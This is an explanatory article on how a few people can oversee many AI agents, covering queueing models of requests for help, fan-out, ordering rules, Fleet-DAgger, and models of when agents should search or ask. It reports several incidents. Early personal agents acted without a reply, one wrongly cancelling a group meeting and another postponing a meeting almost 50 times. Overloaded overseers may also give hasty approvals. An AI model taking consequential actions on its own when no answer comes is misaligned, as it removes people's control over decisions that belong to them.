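# Human oversight of many AI agents: whom to ask, how to combine several people's judgements, and how to coordinate requests for help

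## The problem: many agents, few people

Human oversight of AI agents means keeping people available to answer the questions, approve the actions and correct the mistakes of systems that otherwise work on their own. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) traces concern with this oversight to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that emerged in the early 1980s as computers took over the control of safety-critical systems. The field's main lesson was that new automation changes people's work without necessarily reducing it. By 2026 this change had reached ordinary offices, where one employee may start several agents in a morning and then spend the day answering them. A firm can add agents much faster than it can add people with the knowledge and authority to oversee them.

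An agent is a software system or robot that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A programmer fixes the steps of an ordinary program before it runs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can vet them all beforehand and some checking has to happen during the work. Foster therefore sees overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas the designers of older software could think in terms of commands.

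An overseer is a person who can answer, approve, correct or stop an agent. A request is anything an agent sends to an overseer for an answer, an approval or a judgement. The narrowest kind of request is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks for a yes or no to one proposed action, such as deleting a folder or paying an invoice. Escalation means passing a decision from an agent or a lower reviewer, which may be software, to a person or a higher reviewer.

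### A firm with 12 agents

Suppose a firm runs 12 agents that buy software and services. They look for suppliers, compare offers, open accounts and draft contracts. A purchasing manager, a security engineer and a lawyer oversee them. Each agent works for about 30 minutes between requests for help, and a person takes about 4 minutes to answer each request.

Two requests an hour from each of 12 agents make 24 requests, or 96 minutes of answering in every hour. That is too much for one person. Three people have 180 minutes between them, so the requests take up 53% of their time. (The count errs a little on the high side. An agent that stops until it has its answer sends fewer than two requests an hour, and with instant attention the total would come to about 85 minutes.)

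The 53% is an average over three people who cannot answer one another's requests, so one of them can be overloaded even though the firm has enough people in total. If 16 of the 24 requests are about security, the security engineer gets 64 minutes of work each hour and falls further behind all day, while the lawyer and the purchasing manager share 32 minutes of work.

Suppose one agent finds an analytics service that costs a third of the usual price but would store customer records abroad. The firm has to decide whom the agent should ask, because different people are responsible for the price, the data and the contract terms. If the firm wants more than one opinion, it also needs a way to combine answers that disagree. Meanwhile, the other 11 agents have requests of their own, so a person or a piece of software has to decide which requests go first, which can wait, and which matters the agents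 should decide without asking.

Researchers often study these three questions separately, but the answer to one constrains the answers to the others. Asking all three overseers about every request would take 288 minutes of their time each hour, and they have only 180 between them. At most ten of the 24 requests could go to all three people if the other 14 went to one person each, and that would leave nobody time for the rest of their job.

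### Why the oversight of one agent does not scale

Oversight is easy when one person has one agent. That person set the task, so they are the obvious one to ask, and a slow answer delays only that agent.

When a person overseeing 12 agents spends four minutes on one request, other agents stand idle or carry on unsupervised. The agent that sends the request is unaffected by this and usually has no information about it. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared the agents to children, who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger. Hochstein, who quotes the remark, attributes the problem to agents lacking a good model of the engineer's goals and state at that moment, which leaves them no basis for judging when to interrupt.

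Overseers also differ in skill and authority, and a person can have one without the other. The security engineer may see that the analytics service is unsafe but have no power to cancel the order, while the purchasing manager who can cancel it may miss the danger. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that escalation is ineffective when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide, and that repeated approval requests burden the people who receive them. Agents can also ask the wrong person. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) retells a case in which an employee's name was on a months-old document about company merchandise. Agents kept sending that person requests for T-shirts and mugs long after others had taken over the job. A misdirected request for a mug wastes a minute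 or so, but a similarly outdated document could just as easily send a question about customer data to someone who no longer knows the system and says yes.

When several people do answer, they may disagree about facts or about priorities. The security engineer and the lawyer might disagree about whether the supplier encrypts stored records, which someone can check. Or they might agree on every fact but differ on whether a small legal risk is worth the saving. A majority vote treats both cases alike, but Mirsky and colleagues argue that disputes over facts call for inquiry, while conflicts of interest may call for negotiation. They add that merging people's positions into one recommendation can conceal whose priorities prevailed.

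Finally, one answer may affect several agents. Say four of the firm's agents are each negotiating with a different supplier, and all four suppliers use the same overseas data centre. If each agent asks the lawyer separately, the lawyer spends 16 minutes answering the same question four times. If some of them ask the purchasing manager instead, the firm may end up with two policies. Sharing a single answer saves 12 minutes and keeps the policy consistent, but if the lawyer makes a mistake, it goes into all four contracts.

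### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents, meaning those that an employee starts and steers, were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. The study provides some of the most detailed field data on the scale of the problem, drawn from employment records, logs of AI use, output measures, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

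The size of that ratio depends on how the hours are counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026) explains that agent hours add up the work of every subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task), excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, while human hours are headcount times 40 a week. An employee with six helpers busy in one session would therefore reach six to one without having six separate agents to answer, and the true ratio is lower when staff work more than 40 hours. However, the figure also leaves out agents that run without an employee steering them, which makes it lower than it would otherwise be. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that with those agents included, agent hours had already passed human hours in March.

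Waiting time is a closer measure of the strain on overseers than hours of work, which don't count requests for help. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. At that rate, an agent in the 12-agent firm would wait two hours for every half hour of work.

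That may be less bad than it sounds, because elapsed time includes nights. An agent that works for three and three-quarter hours, sends a question at six in the evening and gets its answer at nine the next morning has been idle for 80% of its session, and quite possibly nobody has lost anything. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for permission also does no damage while it waits. To show harm, one would need to find work that arrived too late to be useful, or approvals that people gave in haste to clear a backlog.

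The estimates of reading time are harder to dismiss. The researchers converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. According to the figures Hochstein draws from the study, a person would need 12 hours to read one week's output in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of that output is routine and nobody needs to read it all, but often the agent itself chooses which parts to raise with a person.

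Employees responded with "meta-work", the study's term for writing specifications and standing instructions for agents, setting agents to review other agents, and building dashboards to watch them. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Park explains that these figures are estimates, produced by an automatic classifier from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. They are shares of sessions, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes them as shares of employees' time. Some meta-work is aimed directly at reducing requests; one employee project was an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Meta-work still takes human attention, and the four minutes per answer in the 12-agent firm include none of it.

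In one reassuring result on quality, the researchers found that agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than handwritten code from the same person, month and directory. But people revert code only for faults they notice, so the comparison cannot count the faults that busy reviewers miss.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the agents and published totals without the raw data. It also tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of agents from those of growth. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of the company's expected stock market listing. Anthropic's staff build AI agents, so they probably run more of them than most workforces do.

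### How many agents people run

Interviews elsewhere give smaller numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research about running several AI coding sessions in parallel. Most worked with two to four sessions at a time, and three was the most common number (8 of the 14). The most that participants had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described giving small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The typical developer may well run fewer, because the study invited people who had often run more than two sessions in parallel, and half of the participants were doctoral interns. The 12-agent firm, with four agents to each overseer, is at the top of the usual range.

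Requests went unanswered even when developers ran about three sessions. Agents' questions and errors needed a quick response, but they were the signals developers missed most consistently. Some developers returned to a session to find it waiting on a question, and didn't know how long it had been waiting. Ten of the 14 had arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, but looking away briefly still led to missed updates. One participant who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. At the 12-agent firm's rates, five or six agents would take 40 to 48 minutes of every hour, which is close to that description. Long and colleagues later built a dashboard that flags waiting agents and tested it in a controlled experiment.

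Each of these developers supervised their own agents on their own work. They still lost track, even though they knew whom the agents should ask and had no colleagues' answers to reconcile. If three people in a firm share 12 agents, they also have to work out whom each agent should ask and how to reconcile differing answers.

### Where the views divide

Some researchers model requests for human attention as a queue and calculate how many agents the available people can serve. Others propose that agents decide together when a question is worth asking, and others focus on sending each question to the person best placed to answer it. There is an older disagreement about how to combine answers. Some treat differences between people's judgements as error that more judgements will cancel out, while others think people have different aims and need a fair rule for combining them. Some would let automated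 reviewers, models that check agents' actions, handle most requests so that few reach a person. Others hold that none of this will work until an organisation has settled who has authority over what and who answers for the result.

Much of the argument depends on two factual questions. The first is whether people still catch errors when they face many requests. If they do, a firm can add agents until its overseers run out of hours. If not, an approval given at the end of a crowded hour provides little protection, and the firm has to reduce the number of requests rather than answer them faster. The second is what happens when many agents ask at once. The 12-agent firm has enough spare time to handle requests that arrive independently. But if one unclear policy stops all 12 agents in the same minute, and each sends a separate request that only the lawyer can rule on, the last agent waits 48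 minutes for its answer, even if the lawyer has had a quiet morning.

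## Treating human attention as a queue to be managed

Robotics researchers faced a shortage of human overseers about twenty years before office workers did, and many treated it as a queueing problem. In this approach, overseers are servers, requests for help are jobs, and the designer must decide how many servers to provide and which job each should take next. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, already had many results on such systems from telephone exchanges and factories.

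Treating human attention as a queue has a lot in its favour. The basic model lets a firm estimate delays before it buys more agents, using only how often agents ask for help and how long people take to answer. Changing the order in which people answer requests also costs much less than hiring. And people's time remains a limit whatever else the firm does, because even with better routing and automated reviewers, some requests still go to people and have to wait.

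Some companies already manage overseers this way. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the firms whose robots call on remote staff when they get stuck. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents escalate.

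### How many agents one person can serve

The simplest calculation uses neglect time, which is how long an agent can work usefully without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long an overseer needs to deal with one agent's request. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as declining from the moment its user stops attending to it. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below the lowest level the user will accept.

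An agent in the 12-agent firm works for 30 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, so it needs a person for 4 minutes in every 34, or 12% of the time. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working, is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For the firm, this gives 30 ÷ 4 + 1 = 8.5. The "plus one" is the agent the overseer is dealing with while the other 7.5 work. Three interchangeable overseers could handle at most about 25 agents.

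Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea on people steering simulated robots through mazes. They ran the trials as races with cash prizes because some earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard. Eight people each had 18 robots, and the controls stayed the same across three levels of robot intelligence. On average, they kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, 2.9 of the middling ones and 5.1 of those that could plan a route. Smarter robots also kept going longer after each command, by about the same proportion. The effort per interaction that Olsen and Wood calculated from these two figures was therefore similar for all three types, as the equation predicts when the controls are the same. This support is indirect, since nobody can measure the effort itself.

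The same experiments exposed two weaknesses. When the researchers measured neglect time in advance, by leaving a robot alone until it stopped, the result was too high, because users who didn't trust the robot stepped in early or gave it shorter errands than it could manage. Interaction time also depended on fan-out. When faster robots brought fan-out down from 4.4 to 1.6, the effort per interaction fell by 28%, probably because people had fewer robots to monitor and less to remember about each. Adding agents should have the opposite effect, so a firm that measures its four minutes with three agents per person can't assume that figure will hold with eight.

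Olsen and Goodrich suspected that the main limit on fan-out was the need to recover context, meaning to work out what a robot has been doing and what has gone wrong. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) includes this in the estimate for drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of class slides on that work, separates three reasons why a drone waits: the operator is solving its problem, is busy with other drones, or has lost track of the situation and is slow to respond.

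When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. It fell by 36% even when the drones acted unless the operator intervened, which should have removed most of the queueing. The same cuts would reduce the firm's 8.5 agents per person to 2.8 or 5.4. Percentages from a drone simulation may not carry over to procurement, although 2.8 is close to the three parallel sessions that were most common among the Microsoft interviewees. If an overseer needs four extra minutes to work out what an agent has been doing, each request takes eight minutes and fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 8 + 1 = 4.75. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, likewise calls the older predictions overly optimistic, because their variables mix what the robot can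 do with how the person behaves.

### Why waiting grows faster than load

Fan-out marks the point at which people run out of time, but agents start waiting long before that. We can estimate the wait by assuming that requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that answer times follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers take little time and a few take very long. If an answer takes four minutes on average, one overseer can answer 15 requests an hour. Load is the share of overseers' available time that incoming requests take up.

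Suppose first that each of the three overseers has a separate queue and receives eight of the 24 requests an hour. The load is 8 ÷ 15, or 53%, and the standard formula for a single server gives the average wait before the overseer starts on a request:

average wait = interaction time × load ÷ (1 − load)

The result is 4 × 0.533 ÷ 0.467, or about 4.6 minutes. The wait is this long, even though the overseer is free for almost half of every hour, because random arrivals bunch together. Two or three requests may come within a minute and then none for a quarter of an hour, and the overseer can't use the quiet time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

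The term 1 − load is the share of the overseer's time left for clearing requests that have bunched up. Raising the load from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth to the overseer's work, but it halves the spare time, and the wait rises from 16 minutes to 36. At 100%, there is no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

If all three overseers take requests from one shared queue instead, the average wait falls to about 0.8 minutes, because no agent ever waits for one person while another is free. More agents use up this advantage quickly:

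| Agents | Requests per hour | Load | Average wait, three separate queues | Average wait, one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 53% | 4.6 min | 0.8 min |
| 15 | 30 | 67% | 8.0 min | 1.8 min |
| 18 | 36 | 80% | 16.0 min | 4.3 min |
| 21 | 42 | 93% | 56.0 min | 17.5 min |

Going from 12 agents to 18 adds half as many requests again and makes the shared queue's wait more than five times as long.

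Like the earlier count of requests, these waits are somewhat too high if agents stop work until they get an answer. With that correction, the shared queue's wait would be about 0.3 minutes with 12 agents and 1.1 minutes with 18, still a fourfold rise. If one event makes many agents ask at once, the assumption of random arrivals makes these estimates too low.

The shared queue requires every overseer to be able to answer any request, but not every overseer at the firm can. If 16 of the 24 requests need the security engineer, as in the earlier example, the other two overseers can't relieve the overload. The firm can reduce it without training everyone in everything. Suppose the lawyer and the purchasing manager split the other eight requests equally. If the engineer writes rules that let the purchasing manager answer the six simplest security requests each hour, the engineer and the purchasing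 manager would each have ten requests, with an average wait of eight minutes.

### Which request to answer first

When several requests are waiting, a person or a program has to choose which to handle first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, note that people find it hard to manage their own attention under a high workload, and look to software for help. The simplest rule is to attend to each agent in turn, but this ignores which agents need help. Ranking the agents by a computed score can do better, though Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor score can be worse than taking turns. If the score measures lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list when it would be best to abandon it.

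For a fixed set of requests and one overseer, there is an exact answer. Smith's rule, from 1956, is to divide the cost of delaying each request by the time it takes to answer, and to start with the highest result. Suppose three requests are waiting for the lawyer:

| Request | Time to answer | Cost of delay | Cost ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence question | 2 min | $2 per min | 1.0 |
| Data question | 4 min | $3 per min | 0.75 |
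| Contract review | 12 min | $6 per min | 0.5 |

In this order the lawyer finishes them after 2, 6 and 18 minutes, and the total cost of delay is $4 + $18 + $108 = $130. Starting with the request that is most expensive to delay would reverse the order and cost $156, because two short requests would wait behind a long one. The rule works because swapping two neighbouring requests changes only their own finishing times, each by the time the other takes, so the cheaper order always puts the higher ratio first.

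The rule works only if the estimates of delay costs are accurate. If agents sound equally alarmed about everything, as the Anthropic engineer complained, the lawyer can't tell from their requests which delays would cost more.

Planning help further ahead is much harder. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) studied robots that each have a sequence of tasks, with one operator who can take over any task to speed it up. They proved that finding the schedule that finishes all the work soonest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their practical algorithm starts with a rough schedule, looks for tasks that hold up the rest, and removes these bottlenecks one by one.

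### Requests that change while they wait

Smith's rule assumes that a request stays the same until someone answers it, but a stuck agent may recover on its own, and a working agent may get stuck. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) models robots that work through a series of tasks and may fail at any of them, entering a fault state. Several operators can assist the robots or take over the controls.

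Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and "restless" means the machines change even when nobody plays them. An exact solution soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, because 12 agents with ten possible states each already have a trillion possible combinations of states.

Dahiya and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988, which scores each agent separately:

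1. Ignore the limit on the number of operators, and charge a price for each minute of help instead. Each agent's problem can then be solved without looking at the others.
2. For every state an agent can be in, find the price at which getting help and carrying on alone are equally good. This break-even price is the Whittle index for that state.
3. At each moment, send the available operators to the agents with the highest indices.

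Suppose two stuck agents both need the security engineer. Delay costs $1 a minute for agent A and $3 a minute for agent B. In any minute, A has a 10% chance of recovering alone and a 50% chance with help. It would therefore take ten minutes on average alone, costing $10, or two minutes with help, costing $2. Helping A saves $8 for two minutes of the engineer's time, so A's index is $4 a minute. B has a 30% chance of recovering alone in any minute and a 60% chance with help. Help would cut its expected cost from $10 to $5 and take 1⅔ minutes on average, so its index is $3 a minute. The engineer should help A first, even though B's delay costs three times as much, because B is much more likely to recover alone.

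The method depends on a condition called indexability. Once the price of help is high enough that help isn't worthwhile in a given state, raising the price further must never make it worthwhile again. Otherwise the state would have more than one break-even price. Dahiya and colleagues worked out when their problem meets this condition. In their simulations, the method came close to the optimum and remained practical for larger fleets. But they assume that all operators are identical and that the system knows their success rates. A firm whose operators include a lawyer and a security engineer can't make those assumptions.

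### Fleet-DAgger and learning from help

Dahiya and colleagues treat the robots' abilities as fixed, but Fleet-DAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2022) lets robots learn from the help they receive. It extends DAgger, an earlier method in which a robot learns from human corrections in situations its own actions lead to. All the robots in a fleet run the same control policy, so one correction can improve every robot and reduce later requests for help.

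At each time step, a priority function gives every robot a score of zero or more, based on its situation and the current policy. A free supervisor goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no help yet, and a robot with a score of zero gets none even if someone is free. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching. The team's preferred function gave top priority to robots that had failed and needed a reset, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, then to those at risk of failing. But for an initial period, it left failed robots idle so that supervisors could spend their time teaching.

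Hoque and colleagues judged these rules by "return on human effort":

return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The reward in their experiments was the number of successful tasks. If the 12-agent firm completed 60 tasks using 96 minutes of overseers' time, its return would be ¼ × 60 ÷ 97, or 0.15. A rule that completed 54 tasks with 48 minutes would score 0.28. The measure discourages needless requests, but it can also favor agents that never ask for help. Agents that completed 20 tasks without asking anyone anything would score 5, far above the rest, unless the reward also counted damage. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical work might call for another objective, such as the fewest failures.

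In simulations with 100 robots and 10 algorithms acting as supervisors, their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives and completed more tasks in all three test environments. In one of them, a robot hand turning a cube, it led to more resets than other methods, perhaps because the task was so hard that a reset robot soon failed again. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the method did best by only a small margin. One explanation Hoque and colleagues offer is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, so a robot can be unsure which move a person would make even when it doesn't need help.

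They also noted as limitations that the model assumes supervisors are identical, have perfect awareness of every robot and can switch between robots instantly. Later research has taken up some of these gaps. Dahiya later worked with Cai and others on how interruptions affect multi-robot supervision, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues had extended the allocation problem to software agents that can look for an answer themselves. In their model, no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal, because the best choice depends on all the waiting questions. This is a reason to decide jointly which agents should ask at all, rather than rely on separate scores, when agents have other ways to get an answer.

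### Sharing an operator of unknown skill

Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, consider several robots that share one operator whose skill is uncertain. Before each step, every robot estimates how much better it would do with the operator's help than alone, and submits the difference as a bid. The robot with the highest positive bid gets the help. All the robots then see how the help turned out and update a shared estimate of the operator's skill.

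A robot that bids only for its own benefit will ask for help too seldom, because it ignores what the others could learn. For example, it may be unclear whether the purchasing manager is good at judging data risks. A minor question would reveal this before a major one comes up, but the agent with the minor question gains little by asking. Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for help that reduces uncertainty about the operator. If the bonus is too small, the robots learn too slowly, and if it is too large, they waste the operator's time on tests.

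In a trial with two robots, the bidding system did as well as a method that planned for both robots together, provided the weight was in the middle of its range. Bidding took 2 minutes per decision, while joint planning took 10.5 minutes, rising to about 193 minutes with a third robot. In a navigation task with four robots, where every move carried a penalty, bidding lost an average of 132 points per robot, while the method of Dahiya and colleagues lost 200. This test favoured bidding because the older method assumes the operator's success rates are known, and here they were not. The test also used simulated operators whose skill stayed constant.

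### The assumption that answers stay equally good

Critics of the queueing view object most that it counts every answer the same, however busy the person who gives it. Suppose the firm has 18 agents and the overseers, tired of the backlog, start approving requests after two minutes instead of four. In the shared queue, the load drops from 80% to 40% and the average wait from 4.3 minutes to about nine seconds. By these measures, oversight has improved enormously, even if nobody is reading the requests properly. If judgement does decline under load, a firm that manages its queue by waiting time will encourage hasty approvals.

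Defenders of the view reply that the mathematics doesn't require quality to be constant. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) let the operator's performance depend on things the system can't observe, such as fatigue or skill, and the system takes this into account when choosing who should be in control. An operator who seems to be tiring would receive fewer tasks. The 2024 bidding system doesn't account for performance that changes during the work or for teams of several operators, and its developers leave both to future research.

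A simpler response is to limit the overseers' load. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes the aim as keeping an operator's workload adequate while avoiding information overload. If the firm found that its overseers judged well only up to a load of 60%, three interchangeable overseers could answer 27 requests an hour, enough for 13 agents rather than the 22 agents their time alone would allow. The queueing model can turn such a threshold into a number of agents, but finding the threshold requires experiments with real people.

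## Letting agents decide together when to ask

Putting requests in a better order doesn't reduce their number. Agents can often find an answer themselves in old orders, emails or project notes, and an agent that asks a person instead may delay another whose question only a person can answer. Some researchers therefore think an agent should compare asking with its alternatives before it sends a request, and take into account the delay to everyone else waiting for the same person.

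### Acting, asking and waiting

The idea of using expected value to decide when to ask a person is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. The value of each option depended on whether the user wanted help, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value.

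Suppose one of the 12 agents is unsure whether the purchasing manager wants an annual licence. On a scale from 0 to 1, buying it is worth 1 if the manager wants it and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 if the manager wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.85 if the manager wants it and 0.8 if not. The agent should then do nothing if the probability that the manager wants the licence is below 27%, buy it if the probability is above 84%, and ask in between. If the manager is busy and interrupting them lowers the value of asking by 0.1, the agent should ask only between 40% and 74%. Horvitz pointed out that such thresholds depend on the user's attention. LookOut also dropped its question if the user was too busy to respond.

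LookOut served one user, so its design did not have to account for how a slow answer affects other people. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) gave members of their research group personal agents that rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. An early version asked its user whether they would attend a meeting and waited indefinitely for the reply, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers then had the agents decide for themselves if no reply came within five minutes. One agent received no reply in time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

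To fix this, they had the agent plan a whole sequence of steps in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. The agent can also add a step that gives it more time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. To value a sequence, it takes the expected quality of the decision at each moment an answer might come, subtracts what the team has lost by waiting, and weights the result by the probability of an answer at that moment. The final version in effect ruled out a fourth postponement.

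These agents considered the colleagues who were waiting for a decision. But each researcher had a personal agent, so the calculation didn't need to cover several agents requesting the same person's attention.

### Searching, asking or working

Wang and colleagues study that situation. In their running example, which resembles the 12-agent firm, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An earlier order may state the requirement, but if none does, the agent has to ask the manager.

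The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, which stays open while the agent searches or works. The manager is available in each period with probability *a*, and answers at most one question in a period when available. A task ends once the agent has finished the work and has the requirement.

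Four things add to the total cost:

- each period of delay to a task (*w*, which is higher for urgent tasks)
- each search (*c*)
- each question sent, because it interrupts the manager (*κ*)
- each answer, because it takes the manager's time (*η*).

A central controller is a program that has information about all the tasks. It chooses what each agent does and which open question the manager answers next, to minimize the expected total cost.

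Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and *α* the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k ÷ [1 − p + p (1 − α)^k]

The denominator is the probability of *k* failures in a row, either because the requirement isn't in the records or because the agent missed it every time. The numerator is the probability that the requirement is in the records and the agent misses it *k* times and then finds it. If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21%, the third 14%, the fourth 8%, the fifth 4% and the sixth 2%.

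Wang and colleagues proved that an agent with no other work left can follow two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. One tells it when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching after it has asked. While the manager is away, another search is worthwhile only if

q(k) × (η + w ÷ a) > c

The term in brackets is what a successful search saves, which is the cost of the answer plus the cost of waiting an average of 1 ÷ *a* periods for the manager. If *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, success saves 3. The agent should then keep searching as long as the chance of success is above 3.3%, which means stopping after five failures.

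When the agent should ask depends heavily on the penalty for interrupting the manager. With the same numbers, it should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At 60, the agent searches for longer before asking than it would after asking, because once it has sent the question, it can no longer avoid the interruption.

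### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

One might expect an agent with plenty to do to leave the manager alone for longer. In the model, it can be right to do the opposite. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the requirement, the chance that they do is 50%, a search costs 0.1, the manager is available half the time, and the other costs are all 1. The expected total costs are then:

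| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The unit of work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first, because half the time the search succeeds and the agent then needs another period to do the work. If the search fails, the agent can do the work while it waits for the manager. The same unit adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking at once. If the manager is available, the agent works while the manager answers. The work takes an extra period only if the manager is away and the agent's search then succeeds, which happens one time in four.

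The better plan therefore switches from searching to asking, and the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. In this example, the switch happens only if *p* is in the narrow band between 0.42 and 0.525. But Wang and colleagues also computed optimal plans for a wide range of settings. In at least 88% of the settings where agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers.

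### Withdrawing a question

Asking at once relies on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the manager is away, the agent searches while it waits, and if it finds the requirement, it withdraws the question so that the manager never has to deal with it. Some interfaces don't allow this, and an agent that has asked must stop searching and wait. In the example with one unit of work, asking at once would then cost 4.00 and searching first would cost 3.60, so the agent should search first.

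Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but makes the manager answer more often, again 75% of the time instead of 50%. The agent finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average and its search costs fall by 0.05, but the cost of sending questions rises by 0.50 and the cost of answers by 0.25. The gain is small and would disappear if the manager's time were valued at 1.2 per answer instead of 1. Across the wider range of settings with repeated searches, withdrawal lowered costs by an average of 1.9% to 6.6%, and in 19% to 40% of cases it both lowered costs and increased the number of answers.

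Wang and colleagues conclude that firms shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask for help. If the purchasing manager ranked the 12 agents by requests per hour, an agent that asks early and keeps working would look worse than one that searches first and finishes later.

### A third task that changes the order

So far there has been only one task. With several, the controller also has to choose which question the manager answers first, and here the model gives a result that affects every method of ranking requests. Consider three tasks with no other work left:

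| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, and one search, costing 0.01, settles whether the answer is in the records. Sending a question costs 0.05 and so does answering it. If the controller makes the best possible decisions after the first answer, the expected total costs are:

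| Open tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B open, answering A first is slightly better. The first period's cost is 5.11 either way: 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and answer, and 0.01 for the other agent's search. If the manager answers A, agent B's search fails 90% of the time, and each failure adds 1.10, or 0.99 on average. If the manager answers B, agent A's search fails only 25% of the time, but each failure adds 4.10, or 1.025 on average.

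Adding C raises the cost of the first period to 5.61. If the manager answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B and C will still need answers, costing a further 2.20 together, and a 10% chance that only C will, costing 0.60. The average is 2.04. If the manager answers B first while agent A searches, there is a 75% chance that only C will be left, costing 0.60, and a 25% chance that A and C will be left, costing 5.20. This average is lower, at 1.75, so the manager should now answer B first.

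A and B are the same in both cases, so a score that depends only on each task's own features would rank them the same way both times. But A should come first in the first case and B in the second, so no such score can always be right. This applies to any adaptation of Smith's rule or the Whittle index that scores each agent separately.

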